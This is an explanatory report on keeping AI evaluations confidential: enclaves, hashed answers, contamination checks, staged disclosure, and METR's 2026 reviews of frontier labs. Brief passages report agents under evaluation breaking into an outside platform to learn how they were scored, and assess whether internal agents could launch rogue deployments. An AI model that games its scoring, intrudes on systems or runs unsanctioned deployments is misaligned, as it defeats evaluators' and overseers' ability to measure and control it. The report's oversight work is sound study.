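Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. OpenAI kept its access. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Only 12 of the 338 problems are public. The same page reports that a June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. These errors may have lasted so long partly because few people could check the private problems.

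### Running tests on the evaluator's own machines

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the evaluator can download them and run the whole test privately. For other models, the developer would have to hand over the weights, which are expensive to produce and dangerous if stolen. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs something the other has good reason to keep secret. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

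Keeping everything on the evaluator's machines also makes the evaluator a target. METR often tests unreleased models, and in February 2026 it described a policy with six levels of confidentiality to manage this risk. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, and only the researchers working on its evaluation can see its output. Staff also make a private copy of the test software for each evaluation.

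An attacker stole a METR credential the following month. According to METR (2026), a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had used AI to write the app that controlled the agents, and a flaw in the app silently disabled its login check. The attacker found the server, asked an agent for its access key to a developer's models, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use a lot of credits and produce many odd error messages. The developer had also donated the credits, so there was no bill to draw attention to the theft and no spending limit on the key.

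In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models began probing METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally left open a way to query the database behind its public transcript viewer. A bug in this entry point could have exposed unpublished evaluation data, including some output from sensitive models that should not have been stored there. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or seen any private data.

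METR considers both incidents near-misses. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems, and added spending alerts to its keys where it could. Transcripts are as sensitive as the tests, because they usually contain the task and a worked attempt at it. The incidents help explain why developers do not hand over weights. If METR had held a frontier model on its own machines, a successful attack could have led to the theft of the model's weights, a far greater loss than some credits.

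Evaluators also have to protect their tests from the models being tested. In July 2026, agents under evaluation broke into an outside platform, apparently to learn how they were scored, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

### Publishing answers only as hashes

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed publishing tests of dangerous knowledge with the answers scrambled, so that attackers can't learn the answers from the test. The answers are scrambled with a cryptographic hash function, which websites also use to store passwords. It turns any text into a string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text.

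1. Each expert writes questions with short, exact answers, and hashes each answer together with its question.
2. The experts answer one another's questions and hash those answers in the same way.
3. An auditor compares the hashes without ever seeing a readable answer, and drops any question that too few experts answered or on which they disagreed.
4. The auditor publishes the questions and the hashed answers. Anyone can then hash a model's answer and see whether it matches.

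An attacker can uncover an answer by hashing guesses until one matches. A yes-or-no question takes at most two guesses. Because each hash includes the question, the attacker can't reuse one list of hashed guesses across the test. Bricman also recommends a deliberately slow hash function, set to take about a minute per guess on one processor core.

This protects less than it seems to. If the answer is one of 100,000 chemical names, trying them all takes 69 days on one core but 100 minutes on 1,000 cores. At 5 to 10 cents per core-hour, the search costs $80 to $170. The evaluator could choose a slower function, but honest users would also wait longer.

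A language model makes guessing much faster. Even if its first answer is usually wrong, the attacker needs at most 100 minutes on a single core when the right answer is among the model's 100 most likely. Bricman replies, correctly, that a model that guesses this well already has some of the knowledge, but the attacker still learns which guess is right.

Bricman also thought that hashmarks would be hard to use for training, because a model gets no credit for a nearly correct answer and each check is slow. This argument is weaker now that developers routinely train models on tasks with pass-or-fail grading. Checking eight attempts at each of 1,000 questions would take 133 core-hours and cost about $7 to $13 at the same prices. A developer can therefore use a hashmark as an automatic grader, even though it hides the answers from a casual reader.

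The readable questions can also draw attention to dangerous topics. Bricman suggests adding many harmless questions as false leads, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions matter, a model could score 90% and get every important one wrong. A developer could also lie about its score. Bricman did not try the method on a model. It is probably best suited to questions with obscure answers that a model can't narrow to a short list.

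### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so even the computer's owner can't read it. An evaluator and a developer can each send secret material to an enclave without showing it to the other. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure.

1. One side rents an enclave from a cloud company. The only special power this gives it is to switch the enclave off.
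2. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software that is running. Both sides check the fingerprint against the software they agreed to.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the test, both encrypted. Either side can conceal parts of its code, provided that the concealed parts call only approved functions that can't send data out.
4. Both sides approve the code. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever they agreed should get it, and shuts down.

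Both sides still have to trust the chip maker and the cloud company not to collude against them. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds that they depend on the chip's secret keys, its built-in software and its resistance to indirect attacks, such as inferring data from timing. Only certain chips support the method, and Google's and Amazon's own AI chips do not.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes an early pilot that OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They used stand-ins for the secret material, testing GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

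*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that a prototype on ordinary processors ran a compressed version of a small Llama model for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text). The same compressed model cost $2.61 on similar processors without the enclave, and the uncompressed model cost $0.12 on a graphics processor. At these rates, a million-token test on the prototype would cost $58 and take six days on one machine, compared with $1.20 on the graphics processor. Compression also lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam from 58.9% to 51.4%, so an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities could underestimate a model.

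Newer graphics processors have their own enclaves, which removes most of this overhead. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reported that Google had used one for two tests of a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the first, AVERI, an independent research institute, used prompts from MLCommons, an industry body that produces benchmarks. These came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. In the second, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

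Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but that figure came from the chip maker in 2023, not from measurements in the pilot. They do not give a total cost. They found that the main obstacle was the human work of legal agreements and code review. One indication of the scale is that Open Philanthropy recommended $10.9 million over two years for OpenMined's work on enclaves for testing frontier models, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*.

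The pilot still required AVERI to trust Google. AVERI could not inspect all the code that ran the model, because some of it was proprietary and would have taken too much work to rewrite. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. The enclave was also in Google's own cloud, and a Google service checked the chip's signature. A dishonest developer in Google's position would have had more opportunity to see the prompts than the method is supposed to allow. The pilot also used a single graphics processor, while the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues name using multiple processors as the next step.

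Even so, the pilot shows that a developer and an evaluator can run a test on real secret material without exchanging it, which no one had done before with a model of this kind. Secure hardware can also prevent a developer from submitting one variant for testing and releasing another. The enclave in Schnabl and colleagues' design publishes a signed record that links the result to a fingerprint of the tested model, so users can later check that they are getting the same model.

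### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that a model with secret weights achieved a certain score, and nobody would have to trust a chip maker. But the developer has to run the model on the questions to produce the proof, and so sees them. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) treat the questions as public. Their method prevents a developer from inventing a score, but it does not keep a test out of training, so an evaluator would need new questions each time.

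Generating the proofs has also been too slow to be practical. In South and colleagues' experiments, one proof for a language model with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes, and a model needs one proof for every token it writes. *DiFR* (2025) reports an estimate that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would need 18 days to generate the proof for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters.

That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token, but a developer can instead prove a finished answer in one go. *Sable* (2026) gives a proving time for zkLLM per parameter and per token, which implies about 13 minutes for the same answer. Sable itself is 40 to 64 times faster, partly because it ran on a faster processor, but it does not hide the weights. Song reports that the most efficient system that does hide them takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove a computation as the model takes to process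 the same text. This would be practical for a short test of a small model, but it is still very slow for agents that write millions of tokens.

### Checking for contamination

Evaluators can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on old questions, which it may have seen, with its scores on new questions of equal difficulty, which it can't have seen. For example, a model might get 72% of 400 old questions right and 60% of 400 new ones.

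The new questions might be harder. To check this, the evaluator tests an earlier model whose training ended before the old questions came out. That model scores 41% on the old questions and 40% on the new ones, so the new questions seem to be about 1 point harder. Subtracting this from the 12-point gap leaves 11 points that difficulty does not explain.

Chance could also produce a gap. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the four scores' squared standard errors. It comes to 4.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 20 points. The evaluator therefore has fairly good evidence of contamination but only a rough idea of how much.

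If the model has memorised a share c of the old questions and always gets those right, its overall score on the old questions rises by (1 − 0.60)c. A rise of 0.11 would mean it had memorised about 28% of them.

Small holdout sets are poor at detecting whether access to the solutions raised a model's score. Suppose a model scores about 25% on FrontierMath, and an evaluator compares its results on 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its results on 50 whose solutions OpenAI doesn't have. Chance alone would produce gaps of up to 13 points 95% of the time, so the holdout could reveal wholesale memorisation but not a modest advantage.

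It is also hard to write new questions of equal difficulty. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes a test that its makers rebuild from each new six-month batch of scientific papers in eight fields. They use the same procedure each time to turn passages into questions about the order of the text, missing words or what comes next, which should keep the difficulty similar. But a model may have read the older papers in training without seeing the questions, so a gap in scores between old and new versions could reflect familiarity with the papers rather than contamination by the test.

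The comparison also can't detect practice on similar tasks, because such practice raises scores on old and new questions alike. But if the practice made the model more capable, as it did for Mehta and colleagues' model, the higher scores are accurate.

### Why clean tests help developers choose

Even with all these protections, a developer can use the scores to choose between model variants, and an uncontaminated test works better for that purpose. Epoch AI said in its reply about FrontierMath that AI companies benefit greatly from uncontaminated test sets.

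In the earlier example with 16 variants, the developer gained 3.2 points by picking the variant with the highest score on a test with an error of 1 point. If the variants had memorised different numbers of test questions, and this added an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 points, the gain would fall to 1.77 × 4/√(4 + 1 + 16) ≈ 1.5 points. An evaluator who then replaced the contaminated questions with secret ones would roughly double the developer's gain.

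The effect is smaller if all the variants trained on the same leaked questions, which is likely when they share most of their training data. Memorisation then raises every score by a similar amount and leaves the ranking mostly unchanged. It still shrinks the differences between scores, because every variant answers the memorised questions correctly. If they have all memorised 28% of the test, a true difference of 5 points shrinks to 3.6, which is easier to miss in a noisy score.

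Evaluators should still keep test material out of training, but they also need to limit how many model variants a developer can test or withhold the scores from the developer. Secure hardware makes withholding scores technically possible, because both sides agree beforehand who will receive the result, and that can be the evaluator alone. But the developer also has to approve the test before it runs, and may refuse if it will never see the result.

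## Deciding who sees the results, and when

Staged disclosure means releasing a finding to different groups at different times or in different detail. An official who decides on safeguards may need only a pass or a fail, while a researcher who wants to check the test needs the tasks and the transcripts. Staged disclosure can keep useful information from rival companies, but it is less effective at keeping it from the developer whose model was tested.

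### The parts of a result

The table lists seven things an evaluator can release separately.

| Part | Who needs it | Harm if it spreads |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that someone ran a test | Regulators and the public, to know that somebody checked | Usually small, but an unusual subject can show what the evaluators suspect |
| Pass or fail | Whoever decides on release and safeguards | Rivals learn that the ability is within reach |
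| Score | Officials and safety researchers who follow the trend | The tested developer can rank its variants, and rivals can see how far behind they are |
| Tasks | Other evaluators, to judge whether the test measures what it should | Developers can train on them, and attackers can learn from hazardous ones |
| Transcripts | Reviewers, to tell a real limit from a faulty test | Developers can diagnose weaknesses and copy successful attempts |
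| Elicitation method | Reviewers, to judge whether the test brought out the model's full ability | Developers can build it into products, and attackers can use it too |
| Explanation of the result | Officials and safety researchers who have to forecast the next models | Rivals learn what drives progress |

Even the existence of a finding can be news. In November 2026, a new group of cryptographers posted an empty link on its website to a "forthcoming statement". WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* reports that the link contributed to speculation about a breakthrough that Anthropic had not yet announced.

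Attackers and rival developers want different parts of a result. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model finds flaws in software and turns them into working attacks. In one Firefox test, the earlier Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. The researchers published these scores, the gist of their prompt, and their way of dividing a program's files among many copies of the model. They withheld details of more than 99% of the flaws because nobody had fixed them yet.

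Withholding details of the bugs was a sensible way to protect software users. But a company that wants a stronger model gains little from one bug in one program, and more from the explanation that Carlini and colleagues did publish. They wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for these skills, which came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A rival could conclude that it needs no special training data to get the same result.

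### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides the information from biological tests into three tiers.

1. Evaluators publish the research question, the general method, the models tested, an example task without hazardous details, the main findings and the study's limitations.
2. They share detailed methods, full analyses, elicitation techniques and complete threat models (accounts of how an attack could happen) only within trusted networks. These include government agencies, researchers, important suppliers and other AI developers.
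3. They give specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets only to those who need them to act, such as the model's developer or a national security agency.

The Forum wrote these tiers to keep information from people who might misuse biology. They do little to prevent acceleration, because the trusted networks include a developer's competitors, who would receive the elicitation techniques and the detailed analysis. This may be acceptable in biology, where few customers want the dangerous knowledge. If evaluators applied the same tiers to automated AI research, competitors would get several of the parts of an evaluation that help them most.

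Many of the Forum's experts wanted evaluators to publish their elicitation techniques, but too few agreed for the techniques to go in the public tier. The Forum suggests that evaluators instead publish how much effort they spent, such as the number of hours, or general principles, such as the use of tools. This is a good compromise, because a reader who learns that evaluators spent 20 hours on elicitation rather than 2,000 can judge how far to trust a low score without learning the specific techniques.

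Evaluators can move some items to a more restricted tier depending on the result. Some experts want more openness when an evaluator claims that a model lacks an ability, since outsiders need to check that the evaluator tried hard enough. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, evaluators may publish little more than the overall level of risk. But readers can learn from what is missing. The Forum recommends withholding a model's name if the test exposes a serious vulnerability. If reports normally give the name, readers can infer from an anonymous report that something is wrong, and they have few leading models to guess from. Evaluators can avoid this by deciding before the test which parts to publish, but they then have less freedom to react to a surprise.

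The Forum also allows evaluators to share a vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. A software patch makes an old attack useless, but there is no equivalent fix for a finding that speeds up AI development, because a training method remains useful to any company that doesn't yet have it.

### Anthropic's levels of access

Anthropic's October 2026 scheme covers what outside evaluators may see and publish. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic became more open during the negotiations and settled on three levels.

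| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| Third | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff | Similar to the second level |

METR is the only evaluator at the third level. Six of its researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's promise that it can't veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the missing information.

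The press accounts differ on what those categories are. Reuters and Infobae report that METR doesn't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture at all. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic can remove these three from a report. The difference matters because METR must see information to judge its importance and to object if Anthropic redacts it.

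Infobae adds that Anthropic considers information about its computing power and training commercially sensitive, and this is also the kind of information that would help rivals most. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's co-founders gave both reasons when the company, under a separate arrangement, redacted METR's November report on its pace of progress. An outsider can't easily tell which reason was decisive, since the same passage can be both a trade secret and a hazard.

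SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is at the first level, so it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, argues that independent conclusions are especially necessary on this subject because the company relied largely on subjective evidence. It proposes that an outside assessor should see all the non-public data, ask follow-up questions and publish at least its conclusions. The public would then know how far to trust the company, without attackers or rivals getting the evidence. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review.

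Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But regulators assign those examiners, while Anthropic chooses its own evaluators, a concern experts raised with Reuters. There is some evidence that a chosen evaluator can still be critical. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that that section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

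### One private report for each company

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR used a four-step procedure to assess whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about their capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
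2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a public report on all four. The companies saw a draft one week before the planned publication date and could comment, but they had no right to approve it.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. The public learned this conclusion but not most of the details behind it. METR let companies anonymise their information and tried not to invite comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. That makes it harder for a rival to find out who is ahead and why. A regulator worried about the whole industry may not need to know this, but one that has to act against a single company does.

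METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company could withdraw silently at any time before it approved the disclosure of its information, so outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. If 30 of 100 companies had serious problems and 15 of those 30 withdrew, 15 of the remaining 85 would have serious problems, or about 18%. Readers would then underestimate how common serious problems were, even if every published sentence were true.

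METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it admits that needing good relations with the companies influenced such decisions. An evaluator can reduce this problem by announcing the participants at the start and marking every redaction with its length and the reason for it. Companies may be less willing to take part on those terms.

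### What the law lets companies withhold

A law can require companies to show officials more than they show the public. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

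The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 distinguished more sharply between what the public and state officials could see. A company could make appropriate redactions in the safety protocol it published, but the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

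Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports, with no redactions except those required by national security law. If a public summary is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, they can prepare one that leaves out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The Code also calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out, doesn't specify what that means.

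These rules limit acceleration mostly as a side effect of protecting trade secrets. A company can usually keep an efficient training method from rivals by calling it a trade secret, but no company has to redact information just because it would speed up the whole field. Trade secrecy provides no protection if a developer wants to publicize its methods, or if a test exposes a weakness that all developers share. Officials who receive the full text also need to keep it secure, and someone has to be able to understand it.

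### The cryptography disclosures of 2026

Anthropic has used staged disclosure several times for weaknesses that its models found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company told the designers of HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, in June 2026 about an attack on it. Anthropic gave advance copies of its research to the US government and industry partners, and published the full attack in July. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so publishing the attack put no users at risk.

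In November, Anthropic prepared four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers, and shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the government. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), researchers in the field heard of the finding after a mid-November workshop at MIT, and three reviewers described it anonymously to a journalist before publication. The leak did little practical harm, because the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains, but it added to days of speculation that AI companies had broken modern encryption.

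OpenAI and Anthropic had already told the US government privately about a more serious finding. While testing unreleased models, they had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They consulted the government about what to disclose and when.

The public learned of this in stages. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger standards. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that the warning followed private disclosures from AI companies, which a US official refused to name. The NSA and two other agencies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. On 5 December the two companies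 identified themselves in a joint statement. They confirmed that the weaknesses were mathematical and did not affect the new US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery.

Some of the government's private dealings with the companies also became public. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, that the companies do such work only in tightly defined teams that coordinate with the agency. It also quotes a senior British official confirming that the discovery was new and valid. None of these reports revealed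 the method.

The staging worked fairly well because defenders could act without knowing the details. They already had a replacement and needed only a reason to adopt it sooner. But the advice still narrowed down where the problem was, because it told people which systems to leave and which to trust. By Blackwell's theorem, any warning that let people make the right decision would have done the same.

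Delay also had a drawback. CBS News reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later, so any sensitive message sent under the old standards while the companies and the government prepared their announcement may remain at risk. But an immediate announcement that included the methods would have helped attackers before anyone had time to respond.

Rival AI developers learned that unreleased models at two companies could find new weaknesses in widely used cryptography. This is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, and it is greater because the two companies succeeded separately, which makes a third more likely to expect success. Withholding the dates at least makes it harder for rivals to estimate how far ahead the two companies are.

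The same approach would be harder to use for automated AI research. An official who hears only that a model has become much better at research has no standard replacement to recommend. To decide what to do, the official may need to know whether progress will continue and what is driving it, and rivals would most like to have that explanation.

### Proving later that a finding existed

OpenAI and Anthropic say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but outsiders can't check this because the companies withheld the dates. If they had published a hash of a written finding, they could have proved later that they had the finding by that day, without revealing its content at the time. The hash would commit them to a document, whereas Bricman's tests used hashes to hide answers.

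1. The author writes the finding in a file and adds a long random string.
2. The author calculates the file's hash and publishes it somewhere that others keep dated copies.
3. When secrecy is no longer necessary, the author publishes the file, including the random string. Anyone can calculate its hash and compare it with the old one.

If the hashes match, the author had the file by the date of the oldest independent copy of the hash, because nobody can feasibly create a different file with the same hash. The random string prevents the guessing that weakens Bricman's tests. Without it, a reader could work out a score between 0 and 100, given to one decimal place, in at most 1,001 guesses.

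Carlini and colleagues used this method in April 2026 for flaws they could not yet describe. They promised to replace each hash with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger (Anthropic, 2026) contained 7,349 hashes. The ledger gives only the hash and a date until Anthropic reports the flaw, then adds the severity and the date of discovery. It names the software and the type of flaw only when the agreed period of secrecy ends. Maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 2 November, so most of the details still needed protection.

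The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated or published the hash. A matching hash proves that the document existed when the hash was published, but readers have to trust Anthropic about the earlier date. An outside service that records when it first received each hash would fix this weakness.

Hashes don't prevent selective disclosure either. A developer could commit to two files, one reporting a dangerous result and the other a safe one, and later reveal whichever suited it. Anthropic's ledger partly addresses this by keeping withdrawn entries and marking them as such. For capability evaluations, the evaluator could require one numbered commitment per test and give an official the right to open them all.

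Evaluators could also use hashes to protect a redacted report. If the evaluator publishes a separate hash of each passage before the company sees the draft, an official who later obtains a redacted passage can check that nobody has rewritten it. The hash can't show that the passage is true or that the test was good. A lone hash published on an unusual date might cause speculation, as the cryptographers' empty link did. It is better to publish hashes routinely, because one important finding is hard to notice among several thousand entries.

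### The tested developer's copy

These arrangements can keep results from rivals, but the tested developer usually sees its own. The Frontier Model Forum includes the developer in its most restricted tier, METR wrote a private report for each company in its pilot, and Anthropic's embedded evaluators work largely with information the company already has. The developer needs these results to repair its safeguards, but they can also help it build a stronger model.

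A developer could limit this by giving the results to its safety staff and keeping them from the staff who train models. Most leading companies already separate the two teams, but both may still read the same documents. A developer could also restrict scores to the staff who work on the evaluation. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes such a rule for model output. The NSA's request for tightly defined teams is similar, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since restricted access to their cryptographic findings. Both measures aim to prevent leaks and theft, however, and neither company has said that it keeps these findings from the people who train its models.

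No one seems to have publicly tested whether a separation between safety and training staff holds, and it could fail for several reasons. Senior managers may decide both whether to release the current model and how to train the next one. If safeguards can't contain a model's hazardous knowledge, safety staff may also need training staff to retrain the model, and those staff would need to know what the evaluators found. Even an unexplained order to delay a release would reveal a high score.

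AI agents that work for both teams could also carry information between them. METR's *Updates* describe two exercises in 2026 in which outside researchers spent three weeks testing internal controls on agents, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Both found several new vulnerabilities. The exercises tested systems for monitoring agents, not a barrier between teams, so they are only indirect evidence about such a barrier. They do show that a company can be unaware of weaknesses in its internal controls.

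Keeping results from the training staff helps even if some leak. Suppose each result has a 10% chance of reaching them before they choose a variant. In the earlier example with 16 variants and an error of 1, the developer's expected gain falls from 3.2 points to 0.32. The protection is weaker for lessons the company can reuse, because a single leaked explanation could improve many later models. Over 12 tests with independent 10% risks, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%.

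Evaluators with employee-level access could check whether a barrier keeps results from training staff. They could record the training plan beforehand, look at who opened a result, and see whether the plan changed in a way the result would explain. They could also ask training staff in private what they had heard. In October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, though for a wider purpose.

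Until someone checks this, an evaluator should assume that anything the safety staff receive will reach the training staff. That is another reason to send officials the full result at once and withhold the developer's copy until the developer has committed to a variant. If the safety staff need to fix a failure sooner, the evaluator should show them that failure without the other variants' scores.

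## A case from 2026: METR's redacted report on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. METR released its conclusions on 5 November, after Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon limit it.

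The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it received (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves its own successors). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, and records of how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms used computing power and data. It also saw staff numbers, surveys, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI systems had done on their own. Some records credited progress to particular members of staff. METR held about 15 interviews, and two Anthropic researchers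 who specialise in measuring this kind of acceleration met it frequently, collected data and did some of the analysis.

Anthropic withheld a small number of items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. METR also never used the unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to use them and relied on records and interviews instead.

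Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. These terms gave Anthropic more control than the scheme it announced in October for evaluators with employee-level access. That scheme limits redactions to categories defined in advance.

### What METR found

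Most METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They still disagreed among themselves, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main measurement behind this is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

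The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within METR's preferred analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, a year of work would bring only about five extra weeks of progress. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It offered two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would suggest that 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would suggest that 1.4 is too low.

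Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was also higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 because METR had included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed a majority of the current speed-up to AI, perhaps 80%, but called this number substantially uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised it to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times. Multiplying the effects of the causes instead of adding them gives almost the same answer, 1.9^0.8 ≈ 1.7.

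This matters for Anthropic's safety threshold, which concerns acceleration caused by AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. The published estimates make her conclusion plausible, but the central estimate is somewhat below a doubling if only AI's share of the acceleration counts.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This was double the gain staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

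A 12-fold gain for individuals can coexist with a doubling for the company. If AI makes 55% of the necessary work 12 times as fast, while the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments, takes as long as before, the overall pace rises by a factor of 1/(0.45 + 0.55/12), or about double. METR did not use this calculation, but it shows why the poll cannot settle the question.

METR heard that AI mostly helped human researchers and rarely made fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that this would change soon. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

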